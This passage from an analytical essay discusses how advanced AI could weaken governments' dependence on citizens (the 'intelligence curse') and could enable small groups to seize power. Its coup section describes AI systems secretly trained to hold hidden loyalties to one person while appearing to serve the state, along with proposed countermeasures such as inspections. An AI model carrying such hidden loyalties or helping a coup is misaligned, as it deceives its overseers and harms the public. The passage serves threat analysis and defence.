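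Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the intelligence curse in a 2025 essay series of the same name. The name comes from the resource curse, in which rulers of some countries rich in oil or minerals tend to neglect their people because exports pay for the government. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison and contrast such states with South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers and invested in schools. Both became democracies after about two generations.

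Norway is an exception to the resource curse. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has remained a democracy. Votes and courts can apparently keep a government responsive even when it has oil revenue. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a government didn't need people for any of these roles. No country has ever been in that position, so all the historical evidence is indirect.

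Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy of having the government tax AI profits and share them out would not solve the problem. People who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for their income, so the state would have more power over them just as it needed them less. Using the state to protect culture from harmful AI would likewise give officials more control over what people read and watch. The damage may also be hard to notice, because people could grow richer for years while their share of the economy and their influence over it shrank.

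Jedlička objects that this story is itself deterministic. The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, and hardly anyone in their account fights back. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better at organising than those earlier workers. Jedlička also expects political systems to respond in different ways. Europe's welfare states may cushion the loss of jobs, and the Chinese government can control both AI companies and what people say about them. He even suggests that the expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

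Jedlička is right that the passive public in this story is implausible, which supports the view that societies will follow different paths for some time. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Hollywood could make films just as well without writers, a writers' strike would cost the studios nothing. Jedlička also notes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Facial recognition can make protest harder too, as its use by Chinese police suggests. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people's work is still valuable, and a society that waits until the harm is obvious may have lost its best means of resisting.

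Competition may also put countries that resist at a disadvantage. If a welfare state grew more slowly because it kept people in charge of its companies, it could fall behind a rival that did not.

This is the most serious objection to the amplification thesis among those that assume AI is controllable. The thesis would be correct at first, because AI would magnify companies' existing desire to cut costs and governments' existing desire to stay in power. But some institutions are good today partly because they need people, and AI could remove that need. If it did, a researcher who measured the quality of a country's institutions in 2026 would be measuring something that AI was about to change. This change is one of the downstream effects that Agre described.

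The objection does not show that every society would have the same outcome. A country whose courts and elections could survive without the government's dependence on workers might do much better than one where only that dependence restrained the ruler. Researchers could look for this difference before AI replaces most labour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of the economy that go to labour and to AI, and how many major company decisions AI makes. If governments became less responsive wherever taxes on wages became less important, including in strong democracies, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. If this happened only where courts and elections were already weak, it would support the thesis.

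### Power in a few hands

Governments might stop depending on the public only gradually, but a small group could exploit the same change quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

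Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of stopping it by refusing or warning somebody. The chance that nobody stops it is less than 1 percent. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, that chance rises to 90 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plan that needs more people still has more chances to fail.

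Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them, so that it appeared to serve the army or government until that person needed it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. Davidson and his colleagues suggest rules that stop AI from helping with coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems.

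Speed could make all three dangers worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly accelerates its own development, the world will face major decisions far faster than its institutions were designed to handle.

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence for the risk is mostly argument about what future systems could do. Rulers have been restrained in the past by their need for human cooperation, and AI would have to replace a great many people, including those who guard buildings and repair equipment, before that restraint disappeared. Strong institutions could also make a coup harder. Courts can order inspections, journalists can investigate rumours, and generals can refuse to buy weapons that take orders from one person.

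But this danger may not follow the usual ranking of strong and weak countries. A well-governed country with a leading AI company could face a greater risk than a badly governed one without such a company, because the people with access to the strongest systems are there. The average honesty of a society is also a poor guide to the honesty of the five people who control its most powerful AI. Jedlička similarly argues that forecasts pay too little attention to individuals and single events.

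A coup of this kind would be a clear case of amplification, because the AI would do exactly what the people controlling it wanted. It would support the claim that technology magnifies intent, but contradict the claim that it magnifies what a society as a whole is already like. German radio was similar after Hitler took it over in 1933. The thesis therefore has to specify whose intentions AI amplifies. To apply it to a country, an assessor would have to find out who can change the instructions of the country's most powerful AI systems, and how many other people would have to agree.
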